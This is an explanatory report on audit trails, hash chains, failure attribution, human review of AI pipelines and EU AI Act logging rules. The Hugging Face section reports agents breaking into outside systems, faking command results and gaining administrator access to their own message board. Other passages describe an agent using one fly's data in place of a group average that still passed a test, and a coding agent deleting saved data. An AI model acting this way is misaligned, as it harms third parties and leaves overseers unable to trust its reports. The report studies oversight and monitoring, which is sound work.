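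That comparison was possible because the log contained the table. If the first agent had never retrieved it, an auditor would have had to go back to the website. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a similar limit in a hypothetical case. A health system uses an assistant to draft visit notes, and its safety office notices that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up. The log can show which version wrote the notes and when the prompt last changed, but the hospital would still have to review the patients' charts to learn what the notes had left out.

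### A hash chain with three entries

An auditor also needs to know that nobody changed the records after the complaint arrived. Many logs protect against this with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

Real systems use complicated functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic shows the principle. Suppose each entry is represented by a number. To compute an entry's hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the entry's number, and keep the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so we use 00 as the previous hash.

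| Entry | Number | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The age is 67 | 67 | 00 | 7 × 0 + 67 = 67 | 67 |
| 2. The score is 3 | 3 | 67 | 7 × 67 + 3 = 472 | 72 |
| 3. Anticoagulants recommended | 1 | 72 | 7 × 72 + 1 = 505 | 05 |

Suppose someone at the clinic later changes the age in the first entry to 76 to hide the mistake. The entry's hash should now be 76, but the log still contains 67. If the person changes that hash too, the second entry's hash will be wrong, because 7 × 76 + 3 is 535 and the hash should be 35 instead of 72. Correcting the second entry's hash then makes the third entry's hash wrong.

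Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash to produce a consistent chain that ends in 46. An auditor will notice only if someone outside the clinic kept a copy of the original final hash, 05. That copy also lets the auditor detect deletion of the latest entries, since the first two entries still match each other if entry 3 is removed.

The toy function is easy to cheat because changing 67 to 167 leaves the hash the same. SHA-256 has so many possible values that nobody can feasibly find a second entry with a matching hash.

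A log that passes this check can still contain an error, such as the age of 67 here. A reviewer who finds the error should record the correction in a fourth entry, so later readers can see what the pipeline originally wrote and who changed it.

### Two designs for a tamper-evident log

Two designs from 2026 use hash chains for different purposes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* records the data used to train or adapt a model, test results, deployments, and changes to prompts or settings throughout the model's life. The same chain records human decisions, including approvals, exceptions to the usual controls, and the reasons for them.

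In the paper's other hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could use the log to look up which version was answering customers that day, which prompt it used and who had authorised the release. Without the log, many organisations would have to piece this together from configuration files and emails. The log shows the order of events but not their causes, so investigators would still have to work out why the chatbot gave bad advice.

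*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) traces a single conclusion back to its evidence. The software has six types of event: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation. In the clinic, the notes would be a source, the model's table an inference, the score a transformation, the recommendation a decision, and a doctor's signature an attestation. Retrieval would apply if the pipeline searched for documents first. Each event lists the earlier events it depends on, so a reviewer can select the recommendation and see every event that led to it in reading order.

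| | The audit-trail design | AuditWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What was running, and who approved it? | What evidence lies behind this conclusion? |
| How entries connect | shared identifiers for the model, data and deployment, plus time order | each entry names the entries it depends on |
| Protection | hash chain, with digital signatures as an option | hash chain |
| Evidence so far | a working prototype | tests of speed and of detecting alterations |

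The clinic would want both AuditWeave's links, which would show that the age came from the 2017 letter, and the audit trail, which would show when template 17 came into use and who approved it.

Nakrani measured an overhead of about 22 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani also altered test logs 2,000 times by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events, and the software detected every alteration. As Nakrani points out, this result follows from how hash chains work, so it mainly confirms that the program has no bugs in these functions. Nakrani leaves storing a copy of the final hash with an outsider to future work. Like the audit-trail paper, Nakrani does not test whether the log helps auditors reach better conclusions.

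Both designs can store a document's hash instead of the document. This keeps patients' notes out of the log, and an auditor can still confirm that notes produced later are exactly the ones the model read. But if the clinic has deleted that version of the notes, the auditor can't recover its contents from the hash. The operator therefore has to decide, within any legal limits, how long to keep the originals and the log, and who may read them.

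### Finding the step that caused a failure

An auditor who knows that a result is wrong can use the log to look for the step that caused the error, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems.

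The benchmark task is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the run's failure into success. For the 76-year-old man with no other risk factor, correcting the misread age changes the recommendation, so the decisive error occurred in the extraction stage.

Three experts took about 84 hours in total to label the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The models tested were much less accurate than an audit would require. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

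Later methods do better. DeFA first works out which steps used information from which others. It then flags suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and assesses whether correcting each step would have made the run succeed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a much simpler approach, training a small statistical model on labelled failures to rank steps by the words and character sequences they contain.

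Some newer benchmarks contain failures caused by deliberately inserted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's builders produced its 12,326 failures by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping the runs that then failed. They therefore know exactly which step caused each failure. The 220 failures in TraceElephant, the benchmark Chen, Wang and colleagues built in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), come from mistakes that agents made without interference.

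| Failures | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (Who&When) | best 2025 results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Natural (Who&When) | DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Natural (TraceElephant) | an agent that searches the full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Natural (TraceElephant) | RecordRoute | not reported | 27.1% |
| Inserted (300 from Who&When Pro) | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |
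| Inserted (6,257 from Who&When Pro) | RecordRoute | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Accuracy on inserted errors is a poor predictor of accuracy on real ones. GLM-5.2, reading each log in one pass, found the exact faulty step in 69.7% of the runs with inserted errors and 17.9% of the natural failures. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of the inserted errors after the researchers masked the words that carry the content, which suggests that inserted steps differ in form from the steps around them. On agent systems missing from its training data, RecordRoute's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about the same as always blaming the last step (49.4%).

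DeFA's result on natural failures is more relevant to an auditor, and most of the improvement seems to come from the method. When Deng and colleagues ran the 2025 study's three simple prompting methods with GLM-5.2, they found the exact step in 17.9% to 31.5% of cases, compared with 52.7% for DeFA. DeFA's advantage is smaller for someone who only wants to know where to start reading. GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the error in 68.5% of cases when it read the whole log in one go, compared with 71.7% for DeFA.

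A short list of candidate steps may serve an auditor better than a single answer. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, Duan and colleagues found that RecordRoute's first choice was the faulty step 37.5% of the time, while its first three choices included that step 77.8% of the time. But these logs averaged only about nine steps, so three random choices would have included the faulty step about a third of the time.

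How accurately a failure can be traced to a step depends on what the log contains as well as who reads it. The original Who&When logs record what each agent wrote but omit the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of those cases a developer could not reliably identify the cause. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own logs, accuracy in identifying the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. With the full logs, being able to rerun the system and test a suspect step raised accuracy only slightly, from 30% to 33.3%.

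### When experts disagree about the responsible step

Scores may be low partly because some questions have no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts marked every step they thought caused a failure in 289 logs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with a program.

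The experts could mark any number of steps and had no guidance on which approach was right, which probably increased the disagreement. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to identify the critical error in each run and agreed far more often. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks that averaged 120. People can therefore agree on shorter logs if they share a definition of what to look for.

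Benchmarks define the responsible stage differently. Suppose the clinic adds a stage that compares the extracted age with the date of birth, and this stage approves the incorrect age of 67. Under the rule in Who&When, the extraction stage is responsible because it made the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant's rule assigns responsibility to the checking stage, because the pipeline could still have recovered until that stage failed. Both verdicts are reasonable, and a builder might use both to decide what to repair, but a clinic that wants to hold one supplier responsible would have to choose a rule before reading the log.

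To diagnose failures, In and colleagues recommend collecting several opinions from models and starting with the steps that most of them identify. Combining models from different developers worked better than asking one model repeatedly. On logs from a hand-built system, the best combination scored 0.50 for agreement with the experts' ranking (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.44 for the best single model.

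The clinic's pipeline should be easier to diagnose than these agent systems because its stages are fixed and an auditor can check each stage's output separately instead of judging one long log. The benchmarks above don't test pipelines of this kind, so they don't measure how much easier diagnosis would be.

### The records behind the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises and is unusually open about its evidence.

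The investigators relied mainly on a copy of an improvised message board, where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and full reasoning trace. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct what each agent had asked others to do. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model involved.

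| Problem with the records | What the investigators did | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts gave no times for individual actions | Estimated the times and compared them with 20 exact ones from OpenAI | Small errors in the order and timing of events |
| Many transcripts lacked some activity | Traced 100 random messages back to the agents that sent them | They estimated that they had just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
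| Agents had faked the results of some commands | Searched for fakes and found them in at least 96 transcripts | Whether subtler fakes had escaped notice |
| OpenAI copied the message board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it | Looked for edited or deleted messages and found no successful attempts | Whether agents had altered any messages |
| There was too much text for people to read | Had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis | Whether those agents had made undetected errors or misled them |

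A hash chain could have helped with only one of these problems. If the system had chained the messages as they arrived, and somebody had kept the latest hash out of the agents' reach, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had edited or deleted messages. The chain would not have exposed the faked results, because they were already false when the system recorded them. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript recorded "SPOOFTEST".

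The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to remedy, because the investigators could not have read the logs by hand in the available time. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

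Some gaps had no obvious connection with tampering. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including all the main attack coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators could not determine why.

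## Human review and correction of intermediate results

A reviewer who checks an intermediate artifact before the next stage uses it can change the result. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in started work after the agents had stopped, so they could explain the attack but not prevent it. Whether this kind of early review improves the result depends on how many errors the reviewer fixes and how often they change something that was already right.

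### Where a person can step in

A person can approve a plan before the work starts, correct an extracted fact, edit a draft, or stop the run.

| Intervention | Example from the clinic | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a plan | agree which records the pipeline will search | enough knowledge of the task to notice a missing step |
| Correct a fact | change the age from 67 to 76 | the patient's notes and time to read them |
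| Edit a draft | rewrite the advice to the patient | medical expertise, plus the facts behind the advice |
| Stop the run | halt the pipeline before the advice goes out | an early sign of trouble and the authority to act on it |

Facts are usually the easiest to correct, because a reviewer can check them against the notes. A reviewer approving a plan has no results to compare it with, and the fault may be a missing step. Any correction is useless if a later stage doesn't use it, as happened with some models in the editing tests.

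In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what a system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the agent systems they observed, builders put more effort into ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, than into helping users understand what the agent had done. An approval prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

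### The arithmetic of checking four stages

Suppose a pipeline has four stages, each right 95% of the time, and the final result is correct only if all four stages are right. If the errors are independent, about 81% of results will be correct. If a reviewer checks every artifact and fixes 60% of the errors, the error rate at each stage falls from 5% to 2%, and about 92% of results will be correct.

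```
No review:            0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.815
Errors left per stage after review: 0.05 × 0.4  = 0.02
With review:          0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.922
```

For 100 patients, the reviewer reads 400 artifacts. About 20 contain errors, of which the reviewer fixes 12 and misses 8. Because the reviewer finds something to fix in only 3% of the artifacts, they may well start to skim.

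The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never damages a correct artifact. There are 19 correct artifacts for every faulty one, so occasional bad edits quickly cancel out the good ones. The next table varies these assumptions, using invented rates.

| What the reviewer does | Correct final results |
|---|---|
| Does not check anything | 81.5% |
| Fixes 60% of errors at every stage | 92.2% |
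| Gets tired, and fixes 60%, 45%, 30% and 15% at successive stages | 88.1% |
| Trusts plausible artifacts, and fixes only 20% of errors | 84.9% |
| Fixes 60% of errors but spoils 1% of correct artifacts | 88.7% |
| Fixes 60% of errors but spoils 5% of correct artifacts | 75.6% |

Errors at different stages may also occur together, since a messy set of notes can cause mistakes throughout the pipeline. In the extreme case, all four stages fail on the same 5% of patients, so 95% of the results are correct without any review. Review then adds little, because the reviewer has to fix all four errors to correct a result. If the reviewer has an independent 60% chance of fixing each error, they correct 13% of the faulty results, and the share of correct results rises only to 95.6%.

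The reviewer may also make the same errors as the model. An old letter that describes a "67-year-old man" could mislead a hurried doctor as easily as it misled the model. A reviewer who fixes 60% of errors in general may therefore fix a much smaller share of the errors this pipeline tends to make.

### Physicians who edited draft clinical notes

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measured whether physicians' edits made an AI system's drafts better or worse. The system, Google's g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but leaves any diagnosis or advice to a physician. After the interview, it drafts a message to the patient and a clinical note covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The overseeing physician sees both drafts next to the full transcript and can edit them before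 either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to an early-career physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all working under the same restriction. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed and edited the draft notes without knowing who had written them. Other physicians then rated the notes before and after the edits.

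The overseers approved g-AMIE's patient message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. But their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. Edits to the human drafts improved the diagnoses more often, in 12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In 43.3% of cases, the raters judged that the overseers had not edited g-AMIE's patient message appropriately.

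Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so they had more room to get worse. The overseers had no training for this task, and they may have wanted different things from a note than the raters did. For example, they often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. But the edits had benefits that the diagnosis ratings would not measure. In the researchers' own reading of the edits, the overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. Follow-up plans also improved, although the choice of tests tended to get worse.

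Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. However, g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than human-written notes and took slightly longer to review, and the overseers found the work demanding. A clinic that adopted such a system to save time would need to avoid filling all of that time with extra patients, because tired reviewers would probably miss more errors.

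### Users who corrected an agent's plan

Editing also damaged good work in an experiment with members of the public. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to complete six simulated everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the six plans contained faults. The table shows how often three of the tasks, and all six together, ended with the correct result.

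| Task | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (good plan, often badly executed) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had taught participants to split such steps, yet few of those who could edit the plan fixed it. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". In the alarm task, participants edited a correct plan and made the result worse.

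On the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Some participants who checked each action caught the mistake by comparing the itinerary with the request. He et al. conclude that checking actions brings more consistent benefits than editing plans, though the differences across all six tasks were not statistically significant. Approving a good plan did not guarantee success either, as 235 of the 717 runs with a plan of the highest quality still produced the wrong result.

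Being involved did not help people judge when to trust the agent. For each of the three faulty plans, at most 27% of any group correctly judged whether to trust it. Involvement also made the work more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence.

A current model would write better plans, but people might not review them more effectively. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its rare failures are harder to notice.

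### Answers, reasoning traces and structured formats

How a system presents its work also affects what reviewers notice. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked participants to find the faulty step.

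| Format | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, picked by majority vote from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
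| A general template, then filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors. Reviewers' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a format. The exact percentages are less certain, because each participant judged only one solution per format in this part of the study. The formats also differed in length and wording, and a direct answer has few steps in which to locate an error.

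Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers who could not easily check the work. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw the answers in one of five forms and judged whether they were correct.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall |
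|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Reasoning traces made people more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call traces persuasive but not informative, which is somewhat too harsh, since readers who saw a trace made as many correct judgements as those who saw arguments for and against the answer. Those arguments were still more useful for a reviewer whose job is to stop errors. A reader's rating of a trace as helpful was no sign that they had judged the answer correctly. Readers accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated as helpful and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they rated the trace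 as unhelpful.

The two studies suggest that a trace helps most when the reader can check its steps. The participants who found planted errors were mostly working on short problems, while those judging DeepSeek's answers faced problems beyond their training. The clinic's table has an advantage because anyone who can read the notes can check an age in it. But neither study tested a table of extracted facts next to its source, so there is still no direct test of whether reviewers do better with such tables than with traces.

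### When there is too much to read

Agents produce records far longer than the solutions in these experiments. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour at 250 words a minute, and few users would do that to check the names of two cities.

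*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's actions. The researchers then tested a new interface meant to help people find errors. According to a summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), it raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. The same review cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing all of it, and a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

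Checking only the final result can miss errors in how it was produced. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's test. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached the result. A stored table with a row for each fly would have made the repeated values easy to spot, but to require one, somebody would have had to know beforehand that the individual averages mattered.

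These cases support the primer's main objection to relying on a "human in the loop". A clinic might name a doctor as the reviewer, perhaps to meet a legal duty of human oversight, without giving the doctor enough time to read the notes or the authority to stop the pipeline. The doctor would then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zones" for people in this position. They want builders to show users selected, relevant information, and they want the organisations that deploy agents to give users time, training and authority.

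Selecting that information is difficult because people need different things from it. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who build and use multi-agent systems at one large technology company. Some wanted to see everything an agent knew at each moment so that they could find bugs. Others thought users would benefit more from a short account of what the system does and what its limits are. The researchers conclude that these aims can conflict, because detail meant for developers may overwhelm users, while a simplified view may hide what a compliance auditor needs.

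The "catch-22" in the title concerns timing. One interviewee said customers want proof that a system works, and start to demand transparency only once they rely on it. Another said developers usually think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the pipeline may have run for months without storing its artifacts. The clinic could avoid this by keeping the full record from the start and showing the reviewer only a small part of it. However, whoever chooses that part also decides which errors the reviewer can see.

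### Choosing what to review

The main reply to sceptics is that people do not have to check everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that people who are constantly asked for approval get used to the requests, grow tired and consent without much thought. It recommends focusing on steps that are uncertain, have serious consequences, are hard to reverse or affect other people.

Reviewers can save effort by concentrating on the stage that makes the most errors. Suppose the extraction stage of a four-stage pipeline is wrong 14% of the time and the other three stages are each wrong 2% of the time. Without review, 81% of the results are correct. A reviewer who fixes 60% of the errors at every stage raises this to 92.2%. A reviewer who checks only the extraction stage, but more carefully, and fixes 90% of its errors raises it to 92.8% while reading a quarter as many artifacts.

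The clinic could also prioritize men who score 1 or 2, since a one-point change can move them across the threshold for anticoagulants. However, this rule relies on the score that the reviewer is supposed to check. If the pipeline misses a man's only risk factor, an old stroke, he scores 0 instead of 2 and the rule does not select him.

Random sampling does not have this weakness. If 5% of the tables contain an error and the reviewer notices 60% of those errors, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 99 tables. That could be enough to expose a repeated fault, such as a prompt that treats old letters as current. But sampling does little for individual patients, because a clinic that reviewed a tenth of its tables would fix only about 6% of the errors. The developers choose what to inspect in their informal spot checks, so they may keep overlooking the same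 kind of error.

Automatic checks can show reviewers where to look in every case. In the fruit-fly laboratory, the lead researcher used a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the plot should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame and the plot could still look plausible. In the clinic, an equivalent check would be an alert when the extracted age and the date of birth disagree.

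For less predictable faults, a model can act as the monitor. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes a test based on real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor receives the session without the objection and must identify the decision that the user needed to check. This task is close to what a busy reviewer needs from a monitor. But the test contains only decisions that users noticed, so a monitor could score well and still miss the kinds of error that people overlook.

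Models also show something like automation bias when they review other models' work. In one comparison in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the reviewing model had correctly answered 48 questions that the other model got wrong, but it kept only 24 of those answers after seeing the other model's solutions. Reviewers told to write down their own answer first kept a correct answer in 143 of 144 such cases. But they also kept their own wrong answers more often, so the method helped only when the reviewer was the stronger model.

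The clinic could try the same method with people by having the reviewer enter the age from the notes before seeing the model's entry. Software would compare the two and flag the field for a second look if they differed. This takes longer than approving a completed table, so it would suit only a few important fields. The results for models also may not carry over to people.

Whichever method it chooses, the clinic can measure how well its reviewers do by planting known errors in copies of old tables, mixing those copies with correct ones, and counting the errors reviewers fix and the correct entries they spoil. When each stage is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who fixes 60% of the errors introduces more errors than they remove if they spoil more than about 3.2% of the correct artifacts. When each stage is right 99% of the time, the limit for the same reviewer falls to about 0.6%, so reviewers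 must edit more carefully as the pipeline improves.

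## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

The law requires certain builders and users of AI systems to keep logs and explain decisions. A clinic therefore has less choice about some of its records than about testing reviewers with planted errors, which is largely optional. Legislators did not write these rules with the difference between a reasoning trace and an intermediate artifact in mind, so deciding which would comply takes some interpretation.

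### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the pricing of life and health insurance. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under a law listed in Annex I. These laws include the EU's medical device law, which usually requires such an assessment for software that informs treatment decisions.

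If a company sells the stroke-risk pipeline as a medical device of this kind, the Act calls the company the provider and the clinic the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | In the stroke example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its life | Log each stage as it runs |
| 13 | Provider | Make the output interpretable, and supply instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to read the logs | Explain each field of the table and how often extraction fails |
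| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias | Show the table beside the notes, with a way to edit it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs on the company's servers |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent, trained people with authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Name a doctor, give the doctor time, and keep the clinic's own logs |
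| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person it affects | Does not apply, because this use is not in Annex III |

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. It does not define an event or, for most systems, list the fields a log must have. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

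A log showing only that the extraction stage ran at 09:14 records an event, but it would not help anyone find patients whose ages the pipeline had misread. Misread ages are an obvious risk in this system, so there is a good argument that the provider should log the table, or at least make it recoverable, though the article doesn't state this. The argument for logging the reasoning trace is weaker. A trace might help explain why the model chose 67, but the provider can monitor how often ages are wrong without it.

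In the earlier example, the patient complained after a year, so a clinic that kept the evidence for only the six-month minimum would already have deleted it. Articles 19 and 26 also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and a clinic whose advice affects the risk of stroke for years would find it hard to defend deleting the table after six months. Other laws, such as those on medical records, may require longer retention.

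Articles 13 and 14 are about whether people can interpret and overrule the output. A table next to the notes suits both, because a doctor can check an entry and change it. A trace alone fits Article 14 poorly, since it did not help Palod and colleagues' readers reject wrong answers. Article 14 does not require the provider to show that reviewers catch errors, so a provider with a well-designed screen could comply even if a hurried doctor approved every table.

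Article 86 would apply if a health insurer used the same pipeline to set a customer's premium. A customer who was worse off as a result could ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The table and the score would supply most of that answer, but the insurer would still have to explain how the score affected the price.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

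Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26, for uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles, for products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
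| Article 86 | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |

The amendments did not reword any of these six articles, but two other changes could reduce what the clinic's provider has to do. One is a new Article 2(13), which allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products already covered by laws that give equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the cases. It could therefore reduce the provider's duties on logging, information and oversight for medical devices. Article 2(13) does not cover the clinic's duties under Article 26.

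Under the other change, if the company starts selling the pipeline before August 2028, the Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to it until its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A pipeline's builder may replace the model or rewrite a prompt every few months, and the amendments don't specify whether that counts as a significant change. A record of model versions and prompt templates would be the natural evidence in a dispute over whether the design had changed significantly.

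EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable. None of its exceptions covers Article 86, so the article applies from the general date of August 2, 2026. But the right it grants depends on the system being high-risk, and the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. If an insurer charged a customer more in autumn 2026, the customer could argue that Article 86 already applies, and the insurer could reply that the Act does not yet class its system as high-risk. Both readings are arguable, and a court may have to choose.

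The amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the new Article 75a, it can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain relevant data. This power is broad enough to cover both traces and artifacts, but it applies only to systems the office supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise medical devices in the first group, so a patient of the clinic could not expect the AI Office to investigate.

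### The unfinished standards on logging

Technical standards could settle what an adequate log contains. Once the EU has officially listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first standard written to support the Act appeared in July 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work.

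Two other documents, both standards, deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. The European one, EN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and addresses the Act more directly. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. DIN, the German standards body, also lists the international text as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*. An iTeh Standards catalogue entry from an earlier stage, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives a publication date of June 14, 2027. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to adapt.

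The finished standards may still not name anything like the clinic's table. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the draft of EN 18229-1 has providers use their own risk management to identify which events to log. A provider that recognised misread ages as a risk would log the extracted age. One that considered only server failures might log much less, and an auditor would have to challenge its risk assessment before asking for better logs.

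### What the code of practice asks about reasoning traces

The AI Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one that might read the clinic's notes. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out a way to comply with these rules. Signing the code is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk".

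A company that signs this chapter agrees to send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report should include a high-level description of the model's architecture (Measure 7.1) and information about material changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The latter includes a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or capability, and information relevant to assessing whether safety measures work. The code's example of such information is that a model's chain of thought is less legible to humans.

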